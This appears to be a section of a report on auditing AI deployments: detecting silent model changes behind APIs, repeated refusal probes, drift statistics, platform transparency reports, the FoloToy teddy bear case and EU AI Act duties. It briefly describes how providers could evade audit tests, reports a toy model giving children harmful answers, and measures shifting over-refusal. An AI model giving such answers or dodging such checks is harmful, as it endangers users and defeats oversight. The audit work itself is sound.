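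This result is narrow because every violation involved one of two approval rules. It also comes from comparing models from two companies, not successive versions of one model, so it can't show how often an update reverses the effect of a prompt. But a deployer that switches models and keeps its prompt may be making this same change, and a comparison of prompts would show no difference.

Barbieri and colleagues also passed each plan through ordinary software that deletes any action that isn't approved. It removed all 466 unapproved actions without dropping any step the human analysts had taken. This kind of control works the same way whichever model wrote the plan, so a model update can't weaken it. But it only works for rules that someone can state exactly, such as "no restoration without recorded approval".

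### Has the model behind the API changed?

An auditor can test statistically for a change that the provider hasn't announced. *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) compared answers from commercial APIs offering four of Meta's open-weight Llama models with answers from the weights that Meta had released. Of 31 endpoints (addresses where a company serves a particular model), 11 gave a different distribution of answers. A company may have compressed the model to save money or fine-tuned it, for example.

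Comparing whole answers is expensive, so Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues used a single token, the word or word fragment that a model produces at each step. Before choosing one, the model gives every candidate token a probability, and some APIs return the logarithms of the highest ones. The test sends the letter "x" to the API ten times in each of two periods and averages each token's log probability. It then measures the average difference:

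difference = (|a₁ − b₁| + |a₂ − b₂| + … + |aₙ − bₙ|) / n

Here *a* and *b* are a token's averages in the first and second periods, and *n* is the number of tokens. Suppose one token's average moves from −0.50 to −0.70 and another's from −1.20 to −1.10. The difference is (0.20 + 0.10) / 2 = 0.15.

These values fluctuate even if the model stays the same, partly because other customers' requests share the same hardware. To allow for this, software repeatedly shuffles the 20 responses into two random groups of ten and calculates the difference between the groups each time. If only 1 percent of the shuffles give a difference of 0.15 or more, chance alone is unlikely to explain the result.

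In trials on small open-weight models, the method could detect a single step of fine-tuning. It was less sensitive to LoRA, a common lightweight kind of fine-tuning, as were the two rival methods. Checking one endpoint every hour for a year would cost $0.14 at GPT-4.1's prices, compared with $146 for the method of Gao and colleagues.

Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues checked 189 endpoints every hour for more than four months. They found from 0.8 changes per endpoint per year at the provider Chutes to 2.2 at Fireworks. Microsoft's Azure had 1.3, but that figure comes from just two changes on four endpoints. The test can't distinguish a new model from new hardware or software, so some of these changes may not have affected safety.

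Only 23 percent of the reachable endpoints on OpenRouter, a gateway to many providers, returned log probabilities. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) introduces a method that needs only the model's answers. It uses "border inputs", for which two tokens are nearly tied as the most likely first token. When output randomness is set to its minimum, repeating an input usually produces the same first token every time. Repeating a border input produces sometimes one token and sometimes the other, and even a tiny change to the model can make it produce the same one consistently.

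To find border inputs, the researchers sent random inputs three times each and kept those that produced more than one first token. This took fewer than 1,500 requests on most of the commercial APIs they tested. The method then detects drift by resampling those inputs later and checking whether the mix of tokens has changed. The researchers demonstrated it on 131 endpoints and reported that it costs one-thirtieth as much as existing methods that use only answers.

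Faults that affect only some requests are harder to catch. In 2025, infrastructure bugs at Anthropic degraded Claude's answers for weeks before anyone detected them, although at their peak they affected 16 percent of requests to Claude Sonnet 4. If the bugs struck at random, ten requests at that peak would have had an 83 percent chance of including at least one affected answer, but one or two odd answers in ten are easy to mistake for normal variation. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) found that when a fifth of the answers came from a substitute model, the method of Gao and colleagues had a detection rate little higher than its false-alarm rate. It also warns that two companies can serve the same model with different software and produce answers that differ enough to fail the test.

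A dishonest provider could also evade the tests by recognising the unusual queries and sending them to the original model, as *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) points out, or by mixing several models to hide the substitution.

These tests are most useful for deciding when to run others. If 5,000 products depend on 20 model endpoints, an auditor could test all 20 every hour for about $3 a year if the endpoints provide log probabilities. If each endpoint changes about once a year, the auditor would get about 20 alerts a year, and after each one could rerun the safety probes on a sample of the products that use that model.

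### AI Watchman's repeated questions

Sending a model the same prompts on a schedule can show whether its behaviour changed, whatever the cause. *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* (Dai, Lurie and colleagues, 2025) describes AI Watchman, a system that does this over months. It covers 421 social issues, from gun policy to censorship in China, using fixed versions of 3,121 Wikipedia pages. Every two weeks it prompts OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 and DeepSeek's chatbot to repeat each page, and records which pages they refuse to repeat. DeepSeek is tested in both English and Chinese. Every week the system also sends the pages to OpenAI's moderation service, a separate classifier.

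Refusals were rare overall, from 1.2 percent for GPT-5 to 3.9 percent for GPT-4.1. OpenAI had announced that GPT-5 would refuse less. It had not announced two other changes that AI Watchman detected:

- Between 18 August and 1 September 2025, GPT-4.1's refusal rate for pages on Israel's global image rose from 20 to 60 percent. GPT-5 and the moderation service showed no similar rise.
- In the first week of September, GPT-5's refusal rate for pages on abortion rose from zero to 20 percent. GPT-4.1's rate reached 30 percent soon afterwards.

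The abortion figures came from very few pages. GPT-5's rise consisted of two pages, "History of abortion" and "Medical abortion", and models don't always treat a page consistently. GPT-4.1 sometimes repeated and sometimes refused the same page in 173 cases, or 5.5 percent of the collection. Dai and colleagues therefore sent several pages to GPT-4.1 another 100 times each:

| Page | Earlier result | Explicit refusals in 100 new runs |
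|---|---|---|
| History of abortion | Regularly refused | 100 |
| Abortion | Newly refused | 88, with indirect refusals in the other 12 |
| Anti-abortion movements | Not refused | 75 |
| Skilled worker (unrelated) | Not refused | 0 |

They concluded that refusals about abortion had probably increased. The third page shows why a single run is weak evidence, because a page that the model refuses 75 percent of the time will still get through one run in four. Without another 100 runs from before the change, nobody can tell how much of that 75 percent was new. An auditor should repeat important probes many times when first approving a product, while it is still possible to measure the old behaviour.

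The causes are unknown. Texas legislators were debating a bill on abortion medication that week, but Dai and colleagues acknowledge they can only speculate about a connection.

A change in the test can also look like a change in the model. In the first round, 103 of GPT-4.1's 166 refusals were due to page length. From 15 August, the researchers shortened the pages it had refused for this reason and asked again, which could have lowered its refusal rate without any change by OpenAI. They also identified refusals by searching for phrases from the first round of answers, so they could have missed refusals if a later model worded them differently. Auditors who use a model as a judge have the same problem if its provider updates it. They can keep a set of old answers, have the judge score them again every month, and investigate if the scores change.

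AI Watchman mostly measured whether models had become too strict. To find products that are becoming dangerously permissive, an auditor would send them requests they should refuse and check whether they refuse fewer over time.

### New users and new purposes

Fixed prompts can't reveal that a product's users have changed. A diet coach built for adult athletes may become popular with teenagers while still giving exactly the same answers to last year's 200 prompts. The public storage bucket similarly became dangerous when a receptionist began saving completed patient forms to it.

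Kath, Badhe and colleagues (2026) warn in *Large Language Models in the Abuse Detection Pipeline* that safety systems can become outdated unnoticed as language and social norms change. A filter that recognises this year's slang for self-harm may miss next year's, even if nobody changes the filter or the model.

The auditor can ask deployers to confirm their product's purpose and users on fixed dates, and check the answers against the product's advertising. A provider that keeps conversations can check whether the mix of topics has changed. The probe prompts also need updating. In Kath and colleagues' LLM-Sentry system, reviewers keep adding newly discovered attacks to a collection of harmful and harmless prompts. An auditor could do the same, but should keep the original set intact and report results on the new prompts separately, because a rise in violations may otherwise only reflect harder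 prompts.

### Telling real changes from chance

Suppose a product broke the rules on 4 of 200 prompts last week and on 12 of 200 this week. If nothing had changed, each of the 16 violations would have been equally likely to fall in either week. The probability that 12 or more fell in the second week is then about the same as getting at least 12 heads in 16 coin tosses:

(1,820 + 560 + 120 + 16 + 1) / 65,536 = 3.8%

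If an auditor checks one product, a difference that would arise by chance in about 3.8% of comparisons is unusual enough to deserve a second look. But an auditor who makes 5,000 such comparisons should expect about 190 differences at least that large even if no product has changed.

The auditor can get more out of the same data by comparing results prompt by prompt. If three of last week's four violations happened again, then one prompt stopped failing and nine started. If either direction were equally likely, the chance of at least nine of the ten changes being for the worse would be 11/1,024, or about 1.1 percent. McNemar's test, which Barbieri and colleagues used to compare plans for the same incidents, is based on this idea. The auditor has to keep the result for each prompt, because the totals of 4 and 12 don't show which prompts changed.

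With thousands of products, even a fairly strict test produces too many false alarms. A daily test that wrongly flags 1 percent of unchanged products would flag about 50 of 5,000 every day, or about 18,000 a year. Auditors can reduce this number in several ways.

The strictest way to limit false alarms is to divide the acceptable risk by the number of comparisons. To keep the chance of any false alarm in a round below 5 percent, the auditor would act only on results that had less than a 0.05 / 5,000, or one in 100,000, chance of occurring if nothing had changed. By the coin-toss calculation, violations would have to rise from 4 to 28 before the auditor acted. Barbieri and colleagues used a slightly less strict version, Holm's correction, but for only six comparisons. With 5,000 products, this approach would miss many real changes.

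Controlling the share of false discoveries usually suits an auditor better. The auditor accepts that, say, 10 percent of the flagged products may turn out to be unchanged. The standard method, the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, sorts the products by the probability that chance would produce a result as extreme as theirs, smallest first. It then finds the last position *k* in the list where

probability ≤ k × 10% / 5,000

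and flags every product up to that point. If the 40th product has a probability of 0.0008, it just qualifies, because 40 × 0.1 / 5,000 = 0.0008. Chance alone would put about 5,000 × 0.0008 = 4 products below that level, which is 10 percent of the 40 flagged. The rise from 4 to 12 would qualify only if about 1,920 products had results at least as extreme.

A simpler method is to retest every flagged product. If the second result is independent of the first, the 50 daily false alarms fall to an average of one every two days. A test that catches 80 percent of real changes would catch 64 percent if it has to detect them twice, but the auditor gets another chance to catch a lasting change the next day. Retesting won't remove errors that the judge repeats, so a person should still read the answers before opening a case.

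An auditor should act on the most serious violations after one confirmed answer, without waiting for a trend. One example is a children's toy that explains how to hide self-harm from a parent.

### Catching slow changes

Comparing each week only with the week before misses gradual change. A rise from 9 violations to 10 is unremarkable, since chance alone would put at least 10 of the 19 violations in the second week half the time. But if a similarly small rise happens every week, the product can become far more dangerous without any single comparison standing out.

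A cumulative-sum test adds up small excesses over a fixed reference. Suppose 4 violations a week are normal for the product and the auditor wants to catch a lasting rise to 8. The auditor picks a value halfway between, 6, and keeps a running total:

new total = old total + this week's violations − 6

If the result is negative, the total goes back to zero, so a run of good weeks can't hide bad ones later. The auditor investigates when the total reaches 10.

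| Week | Violations | Change from last week | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | | 0 |
| 2 | 5 | +1 | 0 |
| 3 | 6 | +1 | 0 |
| 4 | 7 | +1 | 1 |
| 5 | 8 | +1 | 3 |
| 6 | 9 | +1 | 6 |
| 7 | 10 | +1 | 10: investigate |

If the true average stays at 4, chance will push one product's total to 10 only about once in 10,000 weeks. Across 5,000 products, that is one false alarm every two weeks. However, the false alarm rate is very sensitive to the reference. If a product's true average was 5 all along and the auditor set the reference at 4 after one lucky week, the same error across all 5,000 products would produce around 20 false alarms a week. Several rounds of testing at the start are therefore worthwhile.

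The test is slow to detect moderate jumps. A sudden rise to 8 violations a week would take about six weeks on average to trigger an alarm, while a rise to 12 would take about two. An auditor could run the test alongside a direct comparison with the original results, which detects large jumps faster.

Alarms tend to arrive together because thousands of products share a few models. The calculations for false discoveries work best when products vary independently, but a provider's update can change hundreds at once. Before opening separate cases, the auditor should sort the alarms by model, filter and hosting platform. If 600 products on one model get worse in the same week and products on other models don't, the provider probably caused the change and may be able to reverse it for all of them. If one product gets worse while the model on its own still answers the same prompts as it did before,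 the auditor should look first at what the deployer changed.

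## What transparency reports reveal and hide

A provider that finds dangerous products among its deployers can keep the results to itself. Outsiders then can't tell how many there were or whether anyone fixed them. Social media companies have faced similar questions about harmful posts for years, and many now publish transparency reports, with regular figures on how they enforce their rules. Google began the practice in 2010 with figures on government requests, and by 2019 the major platforms were also reporting on their own moderation, as Zornetta recounts in *Beyond Self-Reporting* (2026).

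### Counting removals and sampling views

Most transparency reports count actions, such as posts removed, removals appealed by users and posts restored. Meta's *Report of Management on the Internal Controls* (2022) lists these measures for Facebook and Instagram, along with the proactive rate, which is the share of removed content that Meta's systems found before any user reported it.

Facebook (2021) reported that its proactive rate for hate speech rose from 23.6 percent to over 97 percent, but acknowledged that the rate doesn't show what the company misses. Suppose people publish 1,000 hateful posts, and Facebook removes 97 that its software finds and three that users report. The proactive rate is 97 percent, even though the other 900 posts go unnoticed and stay up.

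Prevalence is the share of all views that go to content that breaks the rules. Facebook (2019) compares measuring it to measuring the concentration of a pollutant in the air. Facebook estimates prevalence by drawing a sample of views and having reviewers label what was on the screen, so a post with a million views is a million times more likely to enter the sample than a post with one. The sample can include posts that nobody reported, which a count of removals leaves out.

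YouTube publishes a similar figure, the violative view rate. Google's *Transparency Report* puts it at 0.63 to 0.72 percent of views in late 2017 and 0.08 to 0.09 percent in late 2024.

Violations this rare are hard to measure with a simple random sample. Barnett (2021), in *YouTube's Violative View Rate Methodology*, describes how YouTube gets around this. YouTube scores videos for risk, samples the riskier views more heavily and reweights the results, as an auditor would with a high-risk group of deployments. In Barnett's hypothetical example, YouTube samples 4,000 views a day and the true rate is 0.2 percent. One day's estimate has a standard deviation of 0.054 percentage points. Averaging the 91 days of a quarter gives a 95 percent margin of error of

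1.96 × 0.054 / √91 = 0.011 percentage points

which is close to the margin of 0.01 that YouTube reported for early 2021. Barnett judged the method sound. But Google paid for the assessment, and he had no access to YouTube's underlying data or code and didn't evaluate the quality of the human reviews.

Platforms also remove posts that break no rule. Meta reviews a sample of its removals to estimate precision, the share that were correct. Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026) puts precision at about 91 percent for Facebook at the end of June 2026, so roughly one removal in eleven was a mistake. A few months earlier, Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) said that Meta wrongly removed less than 0.1 percent of all content produced. The two figures can both be true because the second is a share of all content, most of which is never removed, but a reader who saw only that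 figure could think that removals were almost always correct.

### When the rules or the reviewers change

Prevalence can change even if users see the same material. On Instagram, the measured prevalence of nudity and sexual activity rose from 0.06–0.07 percent to 0.09–0.11 percent in late 2025. Meta attributed the apparent increase to better training for the reviewers who label the samples. YouTube's violative view rate rose slightly in 2025 after the company tightened its rules on gambling, according to Google's *YouTube Community Guidelines enforcement visible changes*.

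On Facebook, the same measure fell from 0.10–0.11 percent to 0.07–0.08 percent in the first half of 2026. Meta attributes the drop to language models that closed gaps in its enforcement. But it had also planned to start using AI to measure prevalence in that report, so outsiders can't easily tell how much of the drop came from the new method.

Even simple counts can be wrong. YouTube reported removing 843 million comments in the third quarter of 2023, then raised the figure to 894 million after finding bugs in its reporting system. Google keeps a public log of such corrections, with the old figures beside the new ones. AI providers would need a similar log, because a new model judge or a revised minimum setting could change their figures even if no deployer changed its product.

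### The EU's reports and database

The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA), passed in 2022, made many of these disclosures compulsory. Online services must report on their moderation at least once a year, and very large platforms (those with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU) must report twice a year. Common templates took effect in July 2025. According to the European Commission's *Harmonised transparency reporting rules*, the first reports in this format were due by the end of February 2026, and very large platforms had until the end of August to report on the first half of the year.

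Platforms must also send a statement of reasons to a public database each time they remove or restrict something. The statement gives the grounds for the decision, the type of content, the dates and whether software made the decision, but not the content itself. Earlier reports gave only totals for six months or more, as *Automated Transparency* (2024) points out, so outsiders could learn little about individual decisions.

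In *The DSA Transparency Database*, Trujillo, Fagni and Cresci (2023) analysed all 353.12 million statements that eight large social media platforms submitted in the database's first 100 days. X's entries were the least plausible. X labelled 99.8 percent of the content as synthetic media, a category meant for things like AI-generated images. It also reported using no automation, yet dated every decision to the day the user created the content, a speed human reviewers could hardly have achieved.

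In its transparency report, Facebook said it had automatically removed 46.68 million pieces of content, but none of its statements in the database recorded a fully automated decision. Trujillo and colleagues could reconcile the figures only by ignoring the difference between full and partial automation.

Platforms can also fill in the required fields without telling readers much. About 83 percent of YouTube's statements had a keyword for the type of violation, and the keyword was always "other". *When Transparency Falls Short* (2026), a later study of moderation during an election, describes earlier findings that platforms formally comply but leave out many useful optional details.

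The common templates made it possible for software to compare the reports with the database. Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci (2026), in *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms*, did this for the second half of 2025, using 630.27 million statements from the same eight platforms. This table covers cases in which a platform enforced its own terms without first receiving a notice from someone else:

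| Platform | Actions in the database | Actions in the platform's report |
|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 183.87 million | 171.81 million |
| Pinterest | 168.57 million | 184.34 million |
| TikTok | 169.18 million | 258.69 million |
| Snapchat | 0.69 million | 19.79 million |
| YouTube, excluding ads | 0.17 million | 29.95 million |
| X | None | 20.87 million |

The two columns should be about the same, but YouTube reported more than 170 times as many actions as it entered in the database. Snapchat had the opposite mismatch for actions that followed notices of illegal content, with 2,961 actions in its report and 1,755,538 entries in the database.

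Trujillo and colleagues can't tell which figures are right or why they differ. Separate teams may have prepared them, or the platforms may have counted actions differently. Matching figures wouldn't prove that they were complete, since a platform could omit the same actions from both sets.

YouTube's report also shows why accuracy alone is a poor measure of a filter. YouTube reported that its automated moderation of users' content had an accuracy of 98.92 percent and a recall (another name for sensitivity) of 0.15 percent. Accuracy can be high despite low recall when violations are rare. If one video in 100 breaks the rules, a filter that does nothing is still 99 percent accurate. An AI provider that published only the accuracy of its guardrails could therefore make a useless one look excellent.

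### Auditors chosen by the platforms

Under the DSA, each very large platform must hire and pay an independent auditor every year. The law bars conflicts of interest and limits how long an auditor can work for the same platform. Zornetta compares the job to auditing a bank, where auditors examine the procedures for spotting suspicious payments instead of reviewing every payment. But platform auditors are still working out the kind of standards that financial auditors developed over decades. In the first round of audits, the platforms supplied some of the compliance benchmarks, according to DSA Observatory's *Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits* (2025).

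In the second round of audits, published in late 2025, 19 of the 21 platforms whose audits were available received a negative opinion overall, according to Compact's *Navigating the next phase of the Digital Services Act*. But only 6 percent of the opinions on individual obligations were negative, down from 11 percent a year earlier, so a platform can apparently fail overall because of a few obligations. KPMG's *Analysis of the 2024/2025 Digital Services Act audit reports* reports that the obligations on content moderation drew the most negative opinions.

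X's first auditor, FTI Consulting, was more critical than its peers. According to DSA Observatory's *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?* (2025), X didn't work to implement FTI's recommendations and hired another firm, BDO. An AI provider that picks its own auditor could do the same. A regulator could guard against this by appointing the auditor, or at least by requiring the provider to explain any change of auditor.

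### Reddit's two layers of rules

Facebook and YouTube each write one set of rules for their whole platform. Reddit is closer to an AI provider with thousands of deployers because its users run their own communities. Reddit enforces a sitewide policy, and volunteer moderators add rules suited to each community, according to Reddit's *AB 587 Terms of Service Report (Q3 2023)*. The sitewide policy works like a minimum setting because communities can't opt out of it.

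Reddit's transparency reports count removals by moderators separately from removals by the company. This shows who does the work, but the moderators' total is hard to interpret because communities have different purposes. A dog owners' group removing a photo of a cat counts the same as a support group removing a post that encourages suicide. Readers also can't use the total to identify communities whose moderators remove nothing.

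Reddit's own removals would be more revealing if the company listed them by community. If Reddit often removes posts that a community's moderators left up, that community probably has a problem. An AI provider could look for the same pattern by comparing how often each deployer's guardrails act with how often the provider's own classifiers flag that deployer's traffic.

Outsiders can also check Reddit themselves, because most communities' rules and posts are public. But AI deployers' system prompts and conversations are usually private, so an AI provider's report would need more detail to be equally useful.

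### How an average hides 50 deployments

Suppose 5,000 deployments have equal traffic. The guardrails of 4,950 block 2 percent of requests, and those of the other 50 block nothing. The average block rate is

(4,950 × 2% + 50 × 0%) / 5,000 = 1.98%

A report that rounded to one decimal place would give 2.0 percent, the same figure as if all 5,000 deployers' guardrails were working. If another 50 deployers switched off their guardrails, the average would fall only to 1.96 percent. A small change in what users ask for could easily have the same effect.

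Assuming equal traffic makes the 50 deployers easier to detect than they would often be in practice. If each had only a hundredth of the usual traffic, the average would be 1.9998 percent.

Percentiles may not reveal the deployments that block nothing. Only 1 percent of deployments do, so the deployment at the fifth percentile blocks 2 percent, the same as the median. The report would have to give the number of deployments that block nothing or almost nothing. An auditor would still need to test those to find out which are dangerous.

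Prevalence has the same weakness. If the 50 products break the rules in 5 percent of their answers and the rest do so in 0.01 percent, the overall rate is

0.99 × 0.01% + 0.01 × 5% = 0.06%

Six bad answers in 10,000 may sound reassuring, but people who use the 50 products get them 500 times as often as everyone else.

*Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes a partial solution used at Pinterest. For each item in its daily sample, Pinterest stores how many views came from each country and each part of the app. Analysts can then calculate prevalence for any country or part of the app without drawing another sample. An AI provider could do the same for groups such as children's products or health advice, but a sample of 5,000 answers would be too small to cover every deployer, because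 it would average only one answer per deployment.

### What AI providers publish

Anthropic has published counts of appeals and banned accounts. OpenAI has published case studies of accounts it banned for scams, hacking and influence operations. These publications show that the companies act against some misuse. But a banned account can belong to one person using a chatbot or to a business with a million customers, so an auditor can learn little about deployers from a total that combines them.

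A count of bans also leaves out milder cases. If a provider warns a toy maker about a weak filter and the toy maker fixes it, the count stays the same, even though an audit should aim for this result.

Outsiders have filled some of the gaps. Shen and colleagues, for example, could track removals from OpenAI's GPT Store because they kept their own record of its contents. Nobody can keep such a record of the products that businesses build through a private connection to a model. Even in the store, the number of removals doesn't show how many misused GPTs remained.

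### What a useful report would contain

A report on deployers' safety would have to describe the deployments themselves as well as the provider's actions. With invented figures for 5,000 deployments, part of it might look like this:

| Part of the report | Figures |
|---|---|
| Coverage | The provider could read the filter settings of 4,600 deployments |
| Self-harm filter on answers | 700 at Low (strictest), 3,600 at Medium, 260 at High, 40 off or only annotating |
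| Below the minimum of Medium | 300 |
| Exceptions | 180 of the 300, including 60 with no end date |
| Repairs | 260 findings: 140 repaired within 30 days, 120 still open after 90 days |
| Random sample | 300 products tested, 3 dangerously permissive |

The first row shows how much the settings data leave out. The 400 missing deployments may use another company's hosting platform or filters that the provider can't read, and they shouldn't count as compliant.

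The provider may count exceptions as compliant, as Azure Policy does, and report that 97 percent of the 4,600 deployments comply. Because the report also gives the number of exceptions, readers can still see that only 93 percent meet the minimum.

The repair figures include open cases because a provider could keep the average time for completed repairs low by never finishing the hard ones. All 140 completed repairs took 30 days or less, but the other 120 of the 260 findings, or 46 percent, have been open for more than 90 days.

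The random sample is the only part of the report that tests what the products do. Three failures in 300 is a rate of 1 percent, but with so few failures the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 0.2 to 2.9 percent, or roughly 10 to 145 of the 5,000 deployments. The report should also give the settings of the products that failed, since some, like the diet coach, may have met the minimum.

### Confidentiality, gaming and cost

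Deployers may object that their settings are trade secrets or that attackers could use them. Totals like those in the table don't identify anyone, but totals for small groups can. If a report grouped health products by country and one country's only health product was a crisis line, readers would know that line's settings. In the public version, the provider could merge any group with fewer than, say, ten members into a larger one, and it could give the full figures to an auditor.

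Providers may want to keep their own failure rates private too. Pinterest treats the absolute prevalence of sensitive violations as confidential, so Dobi and colleagues report mostly relative results. This hides the size of the problem, since a 20 percent fall could mean a drop from 5 percent to 4 percent or from 0.05 percent to 0.04 percent. Meta and YouTube publish actual rates for some of the largest platforms, which suggests AI providers could as well.

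Gaming is harder to prevent. Once the number of deployments below the minimum is public, a provider can reduce it by lowering the minimum, granting more exceptions or searching less carefully. A provider that raises its standards will look worse at first, as YouTube did after it tightened its gambling rules. Publishing each change to the minimum, with one period's results under both the old and new versions, would help readers see when the number changed because the minimum did. The random sample is harder to manipulate if an outside auditor draws it from the full customer list and the provider doesn't know in advance which products it includes.

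Most of the table would be cheap to produce, since platforms already store filter settings and software can count them. Testing costs more, mainly because people have to set up accounts and check the flagged answers. Dobi and colleagues report that Pinterest cut the cost of labelling its samples more than tenfold by using a language model instead of human reviewers, though people still check the model's decisions. The work would fall on a few providers and hosting platforms rather than on thousands of small deployers.

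Agreeing on what to count may take more effort than counting it. All eight platforms departed from the EU's instructions in their first reports under the common templates. TikTok used country codes for some languages, and YouTube gave a link to a PDF instead of its number of users. Trujillo and colleagues recommend checking every file with software before publication. Such checks would catch mistakes like these, but they couldn't show whether two companies mean the same thing by an "automated" decision, or two AI providers by a "deployment".

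## Who can demand access and order a correction

Even after a count of overdue findings is published, someone still has to see each dangerous setting and either change it or make the deployer change it. Often the party that can see a setting can't change it.

| Party | Source of its power | What it can do about a dangerous product |
|---|---|---|
| Provider | Contract and control of the model | Ask for information, add its own filters, cut off access |
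| Hosting platform | Contract and store rules | Impose a minimum setting, refuse or remove the product |
| Hired auditor | The engagement contract | Report and recommend |
| Regulator | Law | Demand documents, order changes, withdraw the product, fine its maker |
| Consumer group or researcher | None beyond ordinary access | Publish, complain, alert the provider |

A provider can act fastest because it controls the model, but its right to read a system prompt depends on its contract with the deployer, and it may not have one if it sells through another company's platform. A deployer that hires an auditor can exclude the system prompt from the audit. Even a legal mandate may not get settings fixed on time, as CISA found when most federal agencies missed its deadline for fixing their cloud settings.

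### The FoloToy teddy bear

FoloToy, a Singapore company, sells Kumma, a teddy bear that talks to children through an AI model. In November 2025 the US PIRG Education Fund, an American consumer group, published tests of several AI toys. According to Michigan Public (2025), Kumma told the testers how to find and light matches and, when prompted, talked in depth about sexual matters. The bear was using OpenAI's GPT-4o.

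The OECD's *AI Teddy Bear Toy Pulled After Giving Harmful Instructions to Children* (2025) records that FoloToy suspended sales and began a safety review. OpenAI suspended FoloToy's access to its models for policy violations. RJ Cross, who co-wrote the PIRG report, welcomed the removal but called it "far from a systemic fix", according to Briefly's *OpenAI Blocks Toymaker After Its AI Teddy Bear Is Caught Telling Children*.

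The bear was back on sale about a week later. FoloToy credited "a full week of rigorous review, testing, and reinforcement" of its safety modules, as quoted in Gizmodo's *AI Teddy Bear That Talked Fetishes and Knives Is Back*. Futurism found that the web portal where customers choose Kumma's model now offered two versions of OpenAI's GPT-5.1, so the suspension appeared to be over.

The consumer group found the problem without access to FoloToy's settings or OpenAI's records, and both companies then acted within days. The check afterwards was weak because the public evidence of a repair came from the company that had sold the faulty toy. FoloToy had strengthened its safeguards and the bear could also use newer models, so parents couldn't tell which change, if either, had made it safer.

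A proper retest would have repeated PIRG's questions many times on every model in the portal. If the bear gave a dangerous answer in 5 percent of runs and nobody fixed it, it would still have a 60 percent chance (0.95¹⁰) of passing ten retests in a row. The tester would need 59 runs without a dangerous answer to be 95 percent confident that the rate had fallen below 5 percent.

### Who counts as a provider in EU law

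The EU's AI Act distinguishes a model from a system, which is a finished product such as a chatbot. Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026), a company that offers a chatbot under its own name is the provider of that system. The law firm Paul, Weiss points out that the transparency rules therefore apply to businesses that build on other companies' models.

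Under EU law, a deployer is someone who uses an AI system under their own authority for non-personal purposes. The maker of the hypothetical diet coach would be a system provider, even if it only wrote a prompt for OpenAI's model. A clinic that licensed the finished coach for its patients would be a deployer. If the clinic built its own chatbot and used it under its own name, it would be both provider and deployer.

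Since 2 August 2026, system providers have had to make sure people know when they are talking to an AI. The notice has to suit children if they are likely to use the product. The maximum fine is the higher of €15 million and 3 percent of worldwide turnover, or the lower of the two for small and medium-sized companies. A toy maker with a turnover of €2 million could therefore be fined at most €60,000.

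The Commission's examples of systems that need such a notice include AI companions and robotic pets. But a toy bear that told every child it was an AI wouldn't break this particular rule if it then explained how to light a match. The Commission notes that meeting the transparency duties doesn't make a system lawful in other respects.

A newer rule comes closer to a legal minimum for guardrails. Since 2 December 2026, the EU has banned systems that generate child sexual abuse material or realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) applies this ban to a general-purpose product if users can foreseeably and repeatedly get such material from it and it lacks adequate safeguards. The safeguards must also correct misuse that people report. An auditor could therefore fail a product under this rule if reported misuse goes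 uncorrected, but the rule covers only these two harms.

### Changes that shift responsibility

The AI Act reserves its most detailed duties for high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants or assess creditworthiness. According to the European Commission's *Article 25*, a company becomes the provider of such a system if it puts its name on an existing high-risk system, substantially modifies one, or changes the purpose of another system so that it becomes high-risk.

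An employer that configures a general office chatbot to rank job applicants becomes the provider of a high-risk system, and the chatbot's maker is no longer the provider of that system. The maker must still supply documentation, explain known limitations and give the employer technical access for testing. These duties do not apply if the maker has clearly specified that its system is not to be changed into a high-risk one. Such a ban may deter some employers, but those that ignore it lose the help they would need to test their systems.

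It isn't settled how large an edit has to be to count as a substantial modification. In general, a change qualifies if it was outside the original compliance assessment and affects compliance or the intended purpose. According to CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), the European Commission's AI Office was still preparing guidance on this and on responsibilities along the supply chain as of June 2026. A single sentence in a system prompt could change a product's purpose, while hundreds of edits to its tone might change nothing important. Deployers should therefore record the reason for each edit as well as its text.

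The law also places duties on providers of general-purpose models, and a company that fine-tunes a model can become one. Not every modification has this effect, according to the law firm Orrick's *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025). The Commission's indicative threshold is a modification that uses more than a third of the computing power spent on training the original model, and removing a model's refusals takes far less. Orrick points out that neither the Act nor the guidelines specify who must ensure that these smaller modifications comply. The company that sells the resulting product can still have duties as a system provider.

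### Which duties apply now

The EU postponed its high-risk rules in July 2026, after the standards companies needed were delayed. The Commission had proposed tying the new dates to the availability of standards, but legislators chose fixed dates.

| Date | What begins to apply |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | The first prohibitions |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties for providers of general-purpose models |
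| 2 August 2026 | Most other rules, including the duty to disclose that a chatbot is an AI |
| 2 December 2026 | The bans on sexual imagery; machine-readable marking by older generative systems |
| 2 December 2027 | High-risk rules for listed uses, such as recruitment |
| 2 August 2028 | High-risk rules for AI in regulated products, such as some toys and medical devices |

European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025, since updated) reports that only one of the harmonised standards for high-risk systems had appeared by October 2026.

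Older systems get a further exemption. If a high-risk system is on the market before its date in the table, the high-risk rules apply only once its design changes significantly. Systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030 even if their design doesn't change. Check Point and AWS also left older configurations unchanged when they introduced safer defaults. The exemption gives companies a reason to describe a major change as minor, so an auditor should compare the current product with a dated copy from before the deadline.

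Once the rules apply, the European Commission's *Article 26* will require deployers of high-risk systems to follow the provider's instructions, assign competent people to oversee the system and monitor how it works. If they have reason to think that using the system as instructed poses a serious risk, they must stop using it and inform the provider and the authorities. They must also keep the automatic logs they control for at least six months. Some model providers keep conversations for a much shorter period, 30 days, but a log of times and errors may not include the conversations.

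Providers of high-risk systems will have to monitor them after release under a written plan. The Commission has until 2 September 2027 to publish a template for the plan. An auditor could ask for the plan to include checks such as repeated probe prompts and a dated list of model updates, which could reveal drift that a filter comparison would miss.

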